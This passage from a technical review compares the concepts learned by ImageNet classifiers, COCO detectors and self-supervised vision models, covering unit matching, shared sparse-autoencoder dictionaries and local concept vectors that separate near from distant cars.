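One version of StyleGAN2 provides a better test because it was trained only on pictures of cats. Its units still matched units in the image-analysing networks, including some for noses and ears. But ImageNet also contains many cats and dogs, so both training sets had plenty of noses and ears. The test therefore shows that a network can learn these parts from a narrower dataset that includes them, but not what happens to a concept that is common in one dataset and rare in the other.

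Correlation can also make a match look more precise than it is. In one generated picture of a briard, a dog breed, the tongue was not visible, but units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 that otherwise responded to tongues were active where the tongue would normally be. The units may both respond to the surroundings of a tongue instead of the tongue itself.

### Shared units in larger models

If networks converge on the features of the visual world, we might expect larger networks to converge more. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They paired image generators with three families of image-analysing models (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio), used 50,000 generated images, and kept only pairs of units that were each other's closest match.

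Larger models had more units in common, but these made up a smaller fraction of each model's units. The number of shared units was roughly proportional to the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The total rose from about 40,000 to 600,000, a factor of 15, so the number of shared units would rise by a factor of about four to seven.

The matches are unlikely to be accidents of the method. Untrained networks produced very few matches, with no consistent trend. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other's, only about 20 to 100 matched pairs remained. The researchers also had GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, classify whether each unit responds to a single coherent feature. In larger models, it classified more of the shared units as coherent and fewer of the unshared ones. In a separate check, it predicted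 which new images would activate a unit with 79% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so its classifications are informative but far from perfect.

Dravid and colleagues explain the slower growth with a simple model of competition for units. They assume that there are more useful features than units, and rank the features by how much they help the network. The usefulness of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. A score sᵣ describes how cleanly some single unit isolates that feature from the others. Training then behaves as if it solved this problem for a network of N units:

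maximise Σᵣ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

Here κ is a constant, so the number of units limits total isolation. Because of the logarithm, making a clean unit cleaner still brings less and less benefit. The best solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. These scores add up to a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. This total can be at most κN, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), which is slower than N. The measured powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

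Features far enough above the cut-off have their own units, which are easy to match across networks. The rest share units in mixtures that vary between networks, so a search for matching units misses these features.

The model assumes that the networks have comparable training data and therefore the same ranking of features, so it can't show that different datasets produce the same concepts. Some features probably rank differently in ImageNet-1k and COCO. Wheels may rank near the top in both, but features that separate dog breeds should rank far lower in COCO. If the model is right, networks trained on the two datasets should have matching units mainly for features that rank high in both.

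The number of shared units grew steadily with model size in DINOv2 but not in its successor, DINOv3. DINOv3's training adds constraints that keep intermediate features similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that these constraints change how features are divided among units. Whether two networks have matching units therefore depends on the training method as well as the images.

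### Three detectors trained on COCO

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, compared concepts in three detectors with different types of backbone, YOLOv5s, SSD and Faster R-CNN. All three were trained on COCO. The study probed them with images from COCO and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The experiment therefore tests the effect of architecture but not the effect of changing the training data.

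One of their methods finds concepts without labels. It breaks a layer's activations down into a few recurring patterns, each a concept vector, and makes a mask showing where each pattern occurs in an image. The researchers then calculated the average IoU between the two networks' masks.

Five patterns extracted from a layer of each detector, using CelebA images, matched one to one across the three networks and corresponded to hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. COCO labels whole people but not their parts, so this supports the expectation that a detector learns concepts beyond its list of categories.

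The match was less complete with COCO images of people. The researchers extracted ten patterns per layer, and some made no sense to a human or had no counterpart in the other networks, though they did find matches for legs, heads and backgrounds. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the COCO images, which makes meaningful patterns harder to extract. They also compared the layers they had found to be most similar by inspection, so the one-to-one match is a best case.

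Their other method starts from a chosen concept. They built training examples by pasting image patches of a concept, such as legs, onto random noise, and fitted a concept vector in each layer. They then measured how closely the layer's activations for each of 200 COCO images aligned with that vector, and correlated these values between layers of different networks. The similarity depended mainly on relative depth, so a concept found halfway through a short network tended to appear about halfway through a longer one. Faster R-CNN's backbone, MobileNetV3, was a partial exception, with similar information both near the beginning and in the middle.

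The patches came from patterns that YOLOv5s had already separated, so this test could only include concepts that at least one of the networks had. It still suggests choosing layers by relative depth instead of by number when comparing classifiers with detectors. It also shows that two networks with different architectures can share concepts for body parts.

### A network trained without faces

Removing a concept from the training images tests more directly whether the data matter. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, researchers removed images with faces from ImageNet-1k and trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images in 736 categories. They then used the output of its last convolutional layer to sort new images, including faces, into categories, and did the same with an ordinary AlexNet.

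The network trained without faces distinguished them from other objects with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary network. The two networks' average accuracy over all categories was nearly the same, at 67.4% and 68.6% respectively. The researchers conclude that a face module had emerged without experience of faces. This is surprising evidence for convergence, since it suggests that a network can acquire a concept from images that don't contain it.

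The accuracy figures show only that the layer as a whole contains enough information to separate faces from other things, which doesn't require a unit for faces. Features for eyes, noses and rounded outlines, which also occur on animals, might be enough. Training without faces also more than doubled the error rate on faces, from 6.1% to 13.5%. Some of that increase could have other causes, because the procedure removed almost half the training images and about a quarter of the classes.

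Face-selective units are also not necessarily evidence of learning. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) measured how an untrained AlexNet with randomly permuted weights responded to faces and 15 other classes of image. They found face-selective units in its last convolutional layer. A face-selective unit in a network trained without faces may therefore be left over from its random starting weights.

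*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* follows face-selective units through training. The researchers trained a network on 500 ImageNet classes with no recognisable faces. The face-selective units were significantly less selective afterwards than in the untrained network. Random weights may provide a rough preference for faces, but this result counts against the idea that training on any natural photographs will maintain or strengthen a concept of faces.

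ImageNet-1k and COCO are less extreme because both contain many people, so a concept for faces is likely to be useful in networks trained on either. The face experiments are more relevant to concepts that one dataset almost lacks. A network trained on that dataset may have features that separate the concept from others but no unit for it.

### Shared dictionaries: finding concepts or imposing them

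Sparse autoencoders can also find concepts that are spread over several units. But autoencoders trained separately on two models produce unrelated dictionaries, and even two runs on the same model can produce different ones. Some researchers therefore train one dictionary for several models at once, so that feature 279, for example, should mean "cat" in all of them.

Thasarathan and colleagues introduced Universal Sparse Autoencoders in 2025. At each training step, the autoencoder encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model as a few active features and is trained to reconstruct the activations of all the models from them. The training does not require two models to activate the same features for the same image.

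*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds such a requirement. For each image, it scores every feature in every model and adds up each feature's scores across models. Only the features with the highest totals can be active, and this set is the same for every model. Training also includes cross-reconstruction, which uses one model's features to rebuild another model's activations.

They tested this on CLIP's image part, CLIP's text part, and DINO, a vision model trained without labels. For each feature, they collected the 50 test items that activated it most in each model and counted their labels. They measured how much the label counts of two models overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical counts.

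| Method | Same active features required | Cross-reconstruction | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | yes | yes | 0.80 |
| SPARC | yes | no | 0.73 |
| SPARC | no | yes | 0.26 |
| SPARC | no | no | 0.17 |
| Universal Sparse Autoencoders | no | random model at each step | 0.22 |

Label overlap is at least 0.73 with the requirement and at most 0.26 without it, so most of the agreement comes from the requirement. When both constraints are absent, nothing links a feature in one model to the feature with the same number in another, so the overlap of 0.17 is probably close to what common labels produce by chance. A score of 0.80 therefore shows that a single dictionary can describe all three models, not that the models already shared 80% of their concepts.

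The low scores don't prove that the models have little in common either. Without the requirement, many features were inactive in one or two of the models, which suggests a training problem. The figure for Universal Sparse Autoencoders also comes from the SPARC team's test, which included a text model, although the method was designed for vision models.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also report how well one model's features reconstruct another model's activations, which is a more informative measure of what the models have in common. With SPARC, features computed from CLIP's image activations accounted for 56% of the variation in DINO's activations, compared with 69% for features computed from DINO itself. But SPARC selects the active features from the models' combined scores, so the features attributed to CLIP already contain some information from DINO. Requiring the models to share active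 features also made reconstruction less accurate, with SPARC accounting for 66% of the variation in CLIP's own image activations, compared with 73% when each model could choose its features freely. Some of the lost variation may be specific to CLIP.

Researchers could train a shared dictionary on an ImageNet classifier and a COCO detector, but it would need to allow features that only one of the networks uses. Otherwise, a classifier's feature for terriers would have to be active in the detector too, even if the detector doesn't distinguish terriers from other dogs.

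### Concepts without a match

A list of shared concepts shows little about convergence unless one also knows how many concepts each network has. Suppose a search finds 50 concepts in both an ImageNet classifier and a COCO detector. That is most of their concepts if each network has 60, but only a tenth if each has 500. The Rosetta method would find 50 in both cases because it discards concepts without a match. Dravid and colleagues warn against treating the shared units as a map of all shared computation.

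An effect of the dataset would be most visible in the discarded part. Units for edges and wheels could match across the two networks, while only the classifier had units for dog breeds and only the detector had units for small, half-hidden cars. The contrast between the dog units of ImageNet networks and the building units of Places networks fits this pattern. So the evidence for a shared core is compatible with training images determining many of the more specific concepts.

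A match may also hold only for some images. If most of the probe images show cars close up, two car units can be highly correlated even if one of them does not respond to distant cars. This difference could matter to someone who wants to apply a finding about a classifier to a detector for street scenes.

A better test would be to train the same architecture from random weights several times on each dataset, keeping the task as constant as possible. Researchers could then match concepts between runs on the same dataset and between runs on different datasets, and count the unmatched concepts in each case. If there were hardly more unmatched concepts between datasets than within them, that would be strong evidence for convergence. The probe images would have to include content from both datasets at a range of object sizes, and the matching would have to allow for concepts spread over several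 units.

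## The view that task and architecture matter more than the images

An ImageNet classifier and a COCO detector are trained on different images, but they also differ in task, labels, input size and usually layers. On a third view, the concepts a network learns depend more on these other differences than on the images. If so, a detector trained on close-up pictures would still learn the concepts typical of detectors, and a classifier trained on street scenes would learn those typical of classifiers.

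People who hold this view agree that a network devotes units to a concept because doing so reduces its errors, but they point out that the task defines what counts as an error. In a photograph of two parked cars, one partly behind the other, a classifier only has to output "car" once, so a single clear wheel may be enough, and the boundary between the cars doesn't matter. A detector has to draw a box around each car, so it needs features that show how far each one extends. A network that has to colour a grey copy of the photograph benefits more from telling paint from asphalt than from telling the cars apart.

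### The same pictures in different networks

A network's design affects its concept units even when the pictures and labels stay the same. Zhou and colleagues trained several variants of AlexNet on the same Places photographs. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture units and fewer object units. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, it had far fewer concept units. Yet the accuracies were close, at about 50.0% for the standard design, 49.2% without dropout and 50.5% with batch normalisation.

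They also widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers after it. The new network had units for many more distinct concepts, but its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the original's. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few concepts.

The number of concept units depends on many things besides the photographs, but networks with different numbers of them may still have learned much the same concepts. Zhou and colleagues showed that when a layer's units are rotated, single units can stop matching concepts while the layer keeps all its information. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for such rotations to happen during training.

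In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) avoid this problem by grouping whole patterns of activation instead of inspecting single units. Their method handles one class at a time:

1. Pass 50 pictures of the class through the network and divide each picture into regions with similar activations. Start at the deepest chosen layer and subdivide its regions at each earlier layer.
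2. Cut out the regions, pass each one through the network again with the rest of the picture blank, and cluster the resulting activations. Each cluster that is large enough counts as a concept.
3. To connect an earlier concept to a later one, fit a concept vector to the earlier concept, as in TCAV. The strength of the connection is the share of the later concept's regions for which moving along this vector would bring the activations closer to the later concept.

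Kowal and colleagues applied the method to 50 ImageNet classes in both convolutional networks and transformers, which can relate distant patches of a picture directly. In the last layer, all the networks had about two concepts per class, typically the object and its background. The networks could still differ in the layers just before the output. For "tow truck", over half of the concepts in the last two layers of a ResNet50 showed mainly background, compared with only one concept in a transformer. Both networks had learned from ImageNet, so the difference must come from the architecture or the training procedure, but one class is not enough to establish a general pattern.

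### Sorting the experiments by pictures and task

To separate the effect of the photographs from that of the task, researchers have to change one and keep the other. Li, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Pre-Training on Object Detection*, trained detectors on ImageNet pictures as well as on scenes. Two other teams trained *self-supervised* networks, which learn from pictures without human labels, on both ImageNet and COCO. They are Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, and El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021), in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*

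These teams used four self-supervised methods. MoCo-v2 and DINO train a network to produce matching features for different crops of the same picture. BEiT and SplitMask hide patches of a picture and train the network to predict their content. The table below also includes OpenImages, a large collection of scene photographs with bounding boxes.

| | Classification or captioning | Detection | Self-supervision |
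|---|---|---|---|
| Object-centred images | ImageNet-1k classifiers | the ImageNet detector of Li and colleagues | MoCo-v2, DINO, BEiT and SplitMask on ImageNet |
| Scene images | Places classifiers; a COCO captioning network | the COCO and OpenImages detectors of Li and colleagues; other COCO detectors | MoCo-v2 on COCO and OpenImages; DINO, BEiT and SplitMask on COCO |

Two networks in the same row differ in task, and two in the same column differ in their pictures. Most pairs also differ in other ways:

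| Comparison | Factor of interest | What else differs | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 on 118,000 pictures from ImageNet or from COCO | pictures | nothing in the set-up | accuracy on other tasks |
| DINO on COCO or on a tenth of ImageNet | pictures | number of pictures, by about 8% | accuracy on other tasks |
| ImageNet classifier or ImageNet detector | task | classes, number of pictures, amount of training | accuracy on other tasks |
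| ImageNet classifier or Places classifier | pictures | labels, pictures per class | concept units |
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet or with CLIP | task | pictures | concepts per class |
| ImageNet classifier or COCO detector | pictures | task, labels, input size, usually architecture | concepts |

The studies that came closest to changing only one factor measured accuracy, which can show that features differ but not which concepts they contain. The studies that examined the concepts themselves compared networks that differed in more than one factor.

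### Learning from colours, puzzles and sounds

Some of the largest differences in concept units come from networks trained without labels. Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to examine 12 self-supervised networks, all but one based on AlexNet. The training tasks included reassembling pictures from pieces, colouring black-and-white photographs, tracking objects through videos and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These tasks predate self-supervised methods such as MoCo-v2 and DINO.

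The networks had many units for textures but relatively few for objects, and an AlexNet trained on Places had units for more distinct concepts than any of them. Their object and part units suited their tasks. The sound network had some of these units, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars helps it to predict sounds. The puzzle network, which had to fit parts of objects together, had units for people's heads. Recognising textures may be enough for colouring and tracking.

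The colouring network had almost no colour units, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that units represent the concepts a task requires. But the network received only greyscale pictures, so it had no colours to respond to and could at most have had units for things that are usually green or blue. The missing colour units are therefore as much an effect of the input as of the task.

Some of the 12 networks trained on video frames, so they differed from the supervised networks in their images as well as their tasks. The difference in images could explain part of the shortage of object units.

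SimCLR, a later self-supervised method, had a different effect on low-level concepts. Like MoCo-v2, it trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture. Kowal and colleagues found fewer low-level concepts in SimCLR-trained versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 than in the ordinary versions. They think this is because SimCLR randomly changes the colours of its training pictures, which makes colour a less reliable feature. So whether training without labels produces many texture units, as it did in the older networks, depends on the details of the task.

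### Captions instead of boxes

A network can form object units without training on a detector's boxes, which show where each object is. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch on COCO captions alone, and it had many object units. Its features went to a second network that wrote a sentence about the picture, and training compared that sentence with five existing captions. A caption such as "a man walks his dog past a bus" names objects without giving their positions.

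Together with the self-supervised results, this suggests that networks form object units when the task rewards naming objects. But the captioning network had a different architecture from the self-supervised ones, and its result is also consistent with the view that scene photographs produce object units. Using Network Dissection on a self-supervised ResNet18 trained on the same COCO pictures would help separate the two explanations. If that network had few object units, the captions would be the more likely cause.

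CLIP is trained on web images and text. Kowal and colleagues compared its ResNet50 with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labels and found similar numbers of concepts per class. In the first of the four layers they examined, the ImageNet network averaged 10.4 concepts and CLIP averaged 11.1. In the last layer, the averages were 3.0 and 2.4.

The connections between the last layer's concepts and the class score differed more, with an average strength of 0.92 in the ImageNet network and 0.63 in CLIP. Kowal and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet may combine concepts less at the end. But some of the difference may come from how the scores are produced. The ImageNet network has an output trained for each class, while CLIP's score measures how well the picture matches the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

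Similar numbers of concepts don't show that the concepts are the same, since two networks could each have three concepts for tow trucks with none in common. The pictures and the task both changed, so the comparison also can't show which caused the differences it found. It gives little support to any of the three views.

### Detectors trained on ImageNet pictures

The experiments by Li and colleagues are better evidence that the task matters. They started with a ResNet-101 trained to classify ImageNet-1k and used it to initialize detectors, which they trained on three datasets: COCO, OpenImages, and 0.92 million ImageNet pictures with boxes for 3,130 classes. They then fine-tuned each detector and the original classifier on smaller benchmarks.

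The table shows the results as percentages. PASCAL VOC tests detection, and a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5 in one column and 0.7 in the other. Caltech-256 tests object classification, and SUN-397 tests scene classification.

| Training before fine-tuning | VOC, IoU 0.5 | VOC, IoU 0.7 | Caltech-256 | SUN-397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification only | 84.6 | 76.3 | 86.3 | 61.5 |
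| then detection on ImageNet pictures | 86.5 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 58.3 |
| then detection on COCO | 86.8 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 57.8 |
| then detection on OpenImages | 86.8 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 59.5 |

Detection training on ImageNet pictures raised the stricter VOC score by 3.7 points. Training the detector on scenes instead added only another 0.7 points with COCO and 1.1 with OpenImages. On Caltech-256, detection training on ImageNet pictures lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, and training on OpenImages gave almost the same accuracy. COCO lowered it by another 2.5 points, but COCO also has far fewer classes and pictures than the other two datasets. In these tests, most of the change came with the switch to detection, and the type of picture added little.

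The ImageNet detector differs from the classifier in more than its task, however. It learned three times as many classes, and it had more training in total because it was first trained on classification. Li and colleagues note that ImageNet pictures usually contain one object, often a large one, so finding it is trivial in many cases. Yet even this easy version of detection had most of the effect.

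Li and colleagues mapped the average activation of the last convolutional layer over each picture to see what had changed inside the networks. The classifier's activations were strongest on distinctive parts of an object, while the OpenImages detector's activations covered the whole object and separated neighbouring objects.

They also moved a blank square over Caltech-256 pictures and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The classifier's probability fell to zero at many positions, such as over the head of a dog or a camel. A classifier built on the detector's features was much less sensitive to the square.

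Size also affected the detector's features more than the classifier's. When Li and colleagues clustered pictures by their features, objects with similar textures but different sizes could be close together in the classifier's feature space and far apart in the detector's. A detector might therefore be more likely to represent near and distant cars as separate sub-concepts.

If classifiers rely on parts and detectors on whole objects, a finding such as "this network recognises cars by their wheels" may not carry over from one to the other. But these last tests compared ImageNet with OpenImages, so the images differed as well as the task. The activation maps also average over all 2,048 units of the layer. A single wheel unit would hardly affect that average, so the detector could still have a concept of wheels.

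### Changing only the photographs

If the task almost entirely determines what a network learns, networks trained on the same task with different photographs should have very similar features. Van Gansbeke and colleagues used MoCo-v2 to train a separate ResNet50 on 118,000 pictures from each of ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages. MoCo-v2 uses no labels, so differences in labelling could not affect the result.

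They then trained linear classifiers on the networks' frozen features. The ImageNet features did better on a benchmark of pets, with 68.9% against 62.6% for the COCO features. The COCO features did better on PASCAL VOC, with 80.9% against 75.8%, and on the scenes of SUN397, with 53.6% against 50.0%. ImageNet features were better for pictures of single objects and COCO features for scenes, as with the ImageNet and Places classifiers.

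Changing only the photographs, from ImageNet to COCO, changed accuracy by up to about six percentage points. Between ImageNet and OpenImages, the largest gap was almost ten points, again on pets. These gaps count against the strongest version of the task view. It is hard to say whether the task or the photographs have the larger effect, because Li and colleagues used other benchmarks and a different network. Without fine-tuning, their classification features scored 84.7% on Caltech-256 and their OpenImages detection features scored 76.7%. That gap is similar in size, but both the task and the photographs differed.

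Most of the gap disappeared when Van Gansbeke and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a new task. For detection on PASCAL VOC, the ImageNet and COCO versions both scored 53.0. Accuracy after fine-tuning therefore does not reliably show whether two networks had the same concepts beforehand.

El-Nouby and colleagues compared several self-supervised methods, keeping the number of training steps constant. They pre-trained networks on all of ImageNet, a tenth of it, or COCO's 118,000 images, then fine-tuned them on iNaturalist-2019, a benchmark of plant and animal species.

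| Method | All of ImageNet | A tenth of ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.4% | 73.1% | 71.9% |
| BEiT | 75.2% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| SplitMask | 75.4% | 75.4% | 76.3% |

DINO was 6.5 points less accurate when trained on COCO than when trained on all of ImageNet. Most of that drop came from having fewer pictures, since training on a tenth of ImageNet, which has about as many pictures as COCO, already lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. El-Nouby and colleagues suspect that DINO depends on pictures of single objects, but the change from objects to scenes accounts for only about 1.2 points. The same change made almost no difference for BEiT and slightly helped SplitMask.

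The effect of the pictures may depend on the training method. DINO and MoCo-v2 both match crops of the same picture, and two crops of a street might show different objects, such as a bus and a dog. Training would push the features of the bus and the dog together. Van Gansbeke and colleagues found that this rarely happens with MoCo-v2's usual settings, because most of the crops overlap. When they forced the crops to overlap less, the features remained about as useful. Pictures of scenes with several objects therefore don't seem to be a serious obstacle for methods of this kind.

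BEiT did not need ImageNet when the final task was detection on COCO. Using a transformer of the same size, El-Nouby and colleagues reached a box score of 46.7 after pre-training on COCO alone and 46.3 after pre-training on ImageNet. The two versions used different codes to describe the hidden patches, but this probably matters little, since swapping the codes on ImageNet did not change iNaturalist accuracy, which stayed at 75.2%. A network can therefore learn features good enough for detection from COCO's photographs, without ImageNet and before it sees any boxes.

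### Training objectives and similarity in 64 models

The networks in most of these comparisons are small or old by current standards. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) covers 64 vision models of many different architectures and sizes, all trained on at least as many images as ImageNet-1k contains. The researchers grouped the models by training objective into supervised classifiers, self-supervised models and models that match images with text.

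They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives two models a high score if both represent the same pairs of pictures as similar. They calculated this score for every pair of models on each of 23 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they then measured the correlation between the two lists of scores. A high correlation means that pairs of models that are relatively alike on one dataset also tend to be relatively alike on the other.

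The training objective had a large effect on how consistent the similarity scores between models were across datasets, while architecture and model size did not appear to be major factors. Self-supervised models had the most consistent scores, while the similarity between supervised classifiers tended to vary more from one dataset to another.

This supports half of the task-and-architecture view. It seems to conflict with the AlexNet experiments, in which design changes had a large effect on concept units. But rotating a layer's units can sharply reduce the number of concept units without changing CKA in its usual linear form. Both results would make sense if architecture mainly affects how a network divides its content among units, and the objective has more influence on the content itself.

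The study measures whether similarities between models hold across datasets, not whether the models have the same concepts, so it doesn't test that explanation directly. The groups also overlap, because models with the same objective often have similar training data or architectures. The researchers compared existing models, so they could not change the objective alone.

### The starting weights of COCO detectors

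Comparisons between existing classifiers and detectors mix the effects of task, architecture and training images. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) studied four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN) and two detectors trained on COCO (YOLOv5 and DETR). No architecture appears in both groups. YOLOv5 has several branches that work at different resolutions, and DETR combines a ResNet50 backbone with a transformer. If the detectors' concepts differ from those of the classifiers, the training images are only one possible reason.

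A detector described as "trained on COCO" may have started with weights learned from other images. The COCO detector of Li and colleagues, for example, started as an ImageNet classifier. DETR's ResNet50 backbone has the same basic design as a common ImageNet classifier, so engineers can copy a classifier's weights into it. Anyone using YOLOv5 or DETR to study the effect of COCO would first need to check the starting weights of the exact version they use.

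If the detector started from ImageNet weights, a concept it shares with a classifier might be left over from that earlier training, so the match would be weak evidence that different photographs lead to the same concepts. Training the detector from random weights avoids this problem, but its task and architecture would still differ from the classifier's.

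## ImageNet classifiers and COCO detectors compared on the same images

*Local Concept Embeddings* (first posted in 2023, revised in 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how the concepts of ImageNet-1k classifiers and COCO detectors compare. Mikriukov and colleagues passed the same labelled images through four classifiers and two detectors and examined how each network represents 19 kinds of object.

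| Network | Task and training set | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | classification, ImageNet-1k | convolutional | 5.5 million |
| EfficientNet | classification, ImageNet-1k | convolutional | 5.3 million |
| ViT | classification, ImageNet-1k | transformer | 86.6 million |
| SWIN | classification, ImageNet-1k | transformer | 28.3 million |
| YOLOv5 | detection, COCO | convolutional | 7.2 million |
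| DETR | detection, COCO | transformer on a convolutional backbone | 41.0 million |

The two groups also differ in task and architecture, and the detectors may have started from ImageNet weights, so a difference between the groups may not come from the training images. Differences within a group show how much two networks can differ even when trained on the same dataset.

The main probe images are 2,382 pictures from COCO's validation set, which resemble the detectors' training images. They have 3,212 masks: 500 for people, 1,622 for eight kinds of vehicle and 1,090 for ten kinds of animal. Each mask covers every object of its category in the picture, so a near car and a distant car share one mask. The study also uses 1,449 pictures from PASCAL VOC, whose scenes are simpler, and 165 photographs of capybaras, which are not a category in either training set.

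### One concept vector for each image

Net2Vec fits one concept vector to all the labelled pictures of a concept. If a network represents near and distant cars with different units, that vector mixes the two and doesn't show that there are two groups. Fitting vectors to random subsets of the pictures hardly helps, because a subset is unlikely to contain mostly distant cars if they are rare in the full set. Mikriukov and colleagues calculate that if 10 out of 100 car pictures show distant cars, a random sample of 10 pictures has less than one chance in a million of containing at least seven of them.

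They therefore fit a separate vector to each picture, a *local concept vector*. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, explain how the two kinds of vector differ. A Net2Vec vector separates any example of the concept from any background, while a local concept vector separates the examples in one picture from the background of that picture. The fitting works as follows:

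1. Pass the picture through the network and record the activation map of every unit in the chosen layer. In a transformer, the outputs for the image patches, put back into their original grid, serve as activation maps.
2. Give each unit a weight, starting at zero. Multiply each activation map by its unit's weight and add up the results.
3. Scale the sum to 100 by 100 positions and use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to turn each value z into a number between 0 and 1. Positions above one half form the predicted mask.
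4. Compare the prediction with the labelled mask and adjust the weights to reduce the loss, for 50 rounds. The final weights are the local concept vector.

The loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ [ α·c·s + (1 − α)·(1 − c)·(1 − s) ]

where n is the number of positions, c is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, s is the predicted value, and α is the share of the picture outside the object. If the object is small, α is close to 1, so its few positions count for as much as the large background. The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which minimising the loss would reward the wrong mask.

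For example, suppose that a layer has only two units, one for wheels and one for small, compact shapes. A picture with four positions shows a car close to the camera and some pedestrians far away. With weights of 2 for the wheel unit and −2 for the small-shape unit, the method gives:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | car | car | pedestrian | pedestrian |
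| Wheel unit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-shape unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| After the sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The predicted mask covers exactly the two car positions. The car fills half of the picture, so α is 0.5. With both weights at zero, every predicted value would be 0.5 and the loss would be −0.25. With these weights, the loss is about −0.45, close to its minimum of −0.5.

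Suppose a second picture shows two distant cars and a bicycle close to the camera. The wheel unit responds to the bicycle and the small-shape unit to the cars, so suitable weights would be −2 for the wheel unit and 2 for the small-shape unit. The average of the two local concept vectors is zero for both units, so it could not be used to find a car in either picture. Keeping the vectors separate shows that this network represents near and distant cars differently.

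In both pictures, the negative weight comes from what is beside the car. Pictures of similar cars can therefore have different vectors because of their backgrounds, which matters when interpreting groups of vectors.

### Near and distant cars

Mikriukov and colleagues find sub-concepts by clustering the local concept vectors of one category. Each vector starts as its own cluster. The procedure then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance, until a tree connects all of them. They cut the tree at a distance chosen by hand, which leaves a few large clusters, then average the vectors in each cluster and use the average to predict masks.

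Both detectors had three clusters for cars, which the researchers describe as near, middle-distance and distant cars. In all four classifiers, they found only near and middle-distance cars. This is the study's clearest difference between the detectors and the classifiers, and it is what one would expect from the sizes of the objects in the training pictures.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. ImageNet-1k's pictures focus on single objects, so the classifiers may have been trained on few distant cars. Classifiers also tend to have coarse activation maps in their deeper layers, where a distant car may be too small to register. The last layers of a convolutional classifier often have a 7-by-7 grid, and each position covers about 2% of the picture, roughly twice the area of the median COCO object.

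The study doesn't test either reason separately. The second is hard to rule out because the comparison uses the last tested layer of each classifier but an earlier layer of each detector. ViT is a partial exception. Its grid stays the same size in every block, so a loss of resolution with depth can't explain why it has no cluster for distant cars, although the grid may be too coarse throughout.

Some of the difference might also come from vectors that the method failed to fit. On a sample of 950 COCO pictures, Mikriukov and colleagues counted how often the predicted mask did not overlap the object. This failure rate was 10.2% in ViT's last tested layer and 6.7% in SWIN's, compared with 0.6% in the layer used for DETR. Small objects are a common cause of failure, and a few disappear when their masks are scaled to 100 by 100. Failed fits could therefore be why no group of distant cars appeared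 in ViT or SWIN. They are a less likely explanation for MobileNetV3, which also lacked such a group but failed on only 0.6% of the sample.

The clusters could also partly reflect backgrounds, since a car close to the camera often fills most of the picture, while a distant one is likely to have a road, buildings and other vehicles around it. For people, the clusters followed pose, clothing, activity and background as well as distance, with smaller groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. Schwalbe and colleagues later confirmed that concept vectors of this kind often depend on the background, and that some work worse on road scenes. Pasting the same near and distant cars onto many backgrounds would show whether the three groups remain.

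Cars are also the only category for which Mikriukov and colleagues show the distance groups in detail. They report similar groupings for other categories, but only from visual inspection. They chose by hand where to cut the clustering tree, so a different threshold might split the classifiers' cars into three groups or the detectors' into two. The test would be stronger if they set a rule for cutting the tree in advance and compared the clusters with the measured size of each car.

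Researchers could test whether the pictures or the task matter more by examining a detector trained on ImageNet pictures, like the one Li and colleagues built. If it had no group for distant cars, the training pictures would be a more likely cause than the task.

### Does one vector work at every distance?

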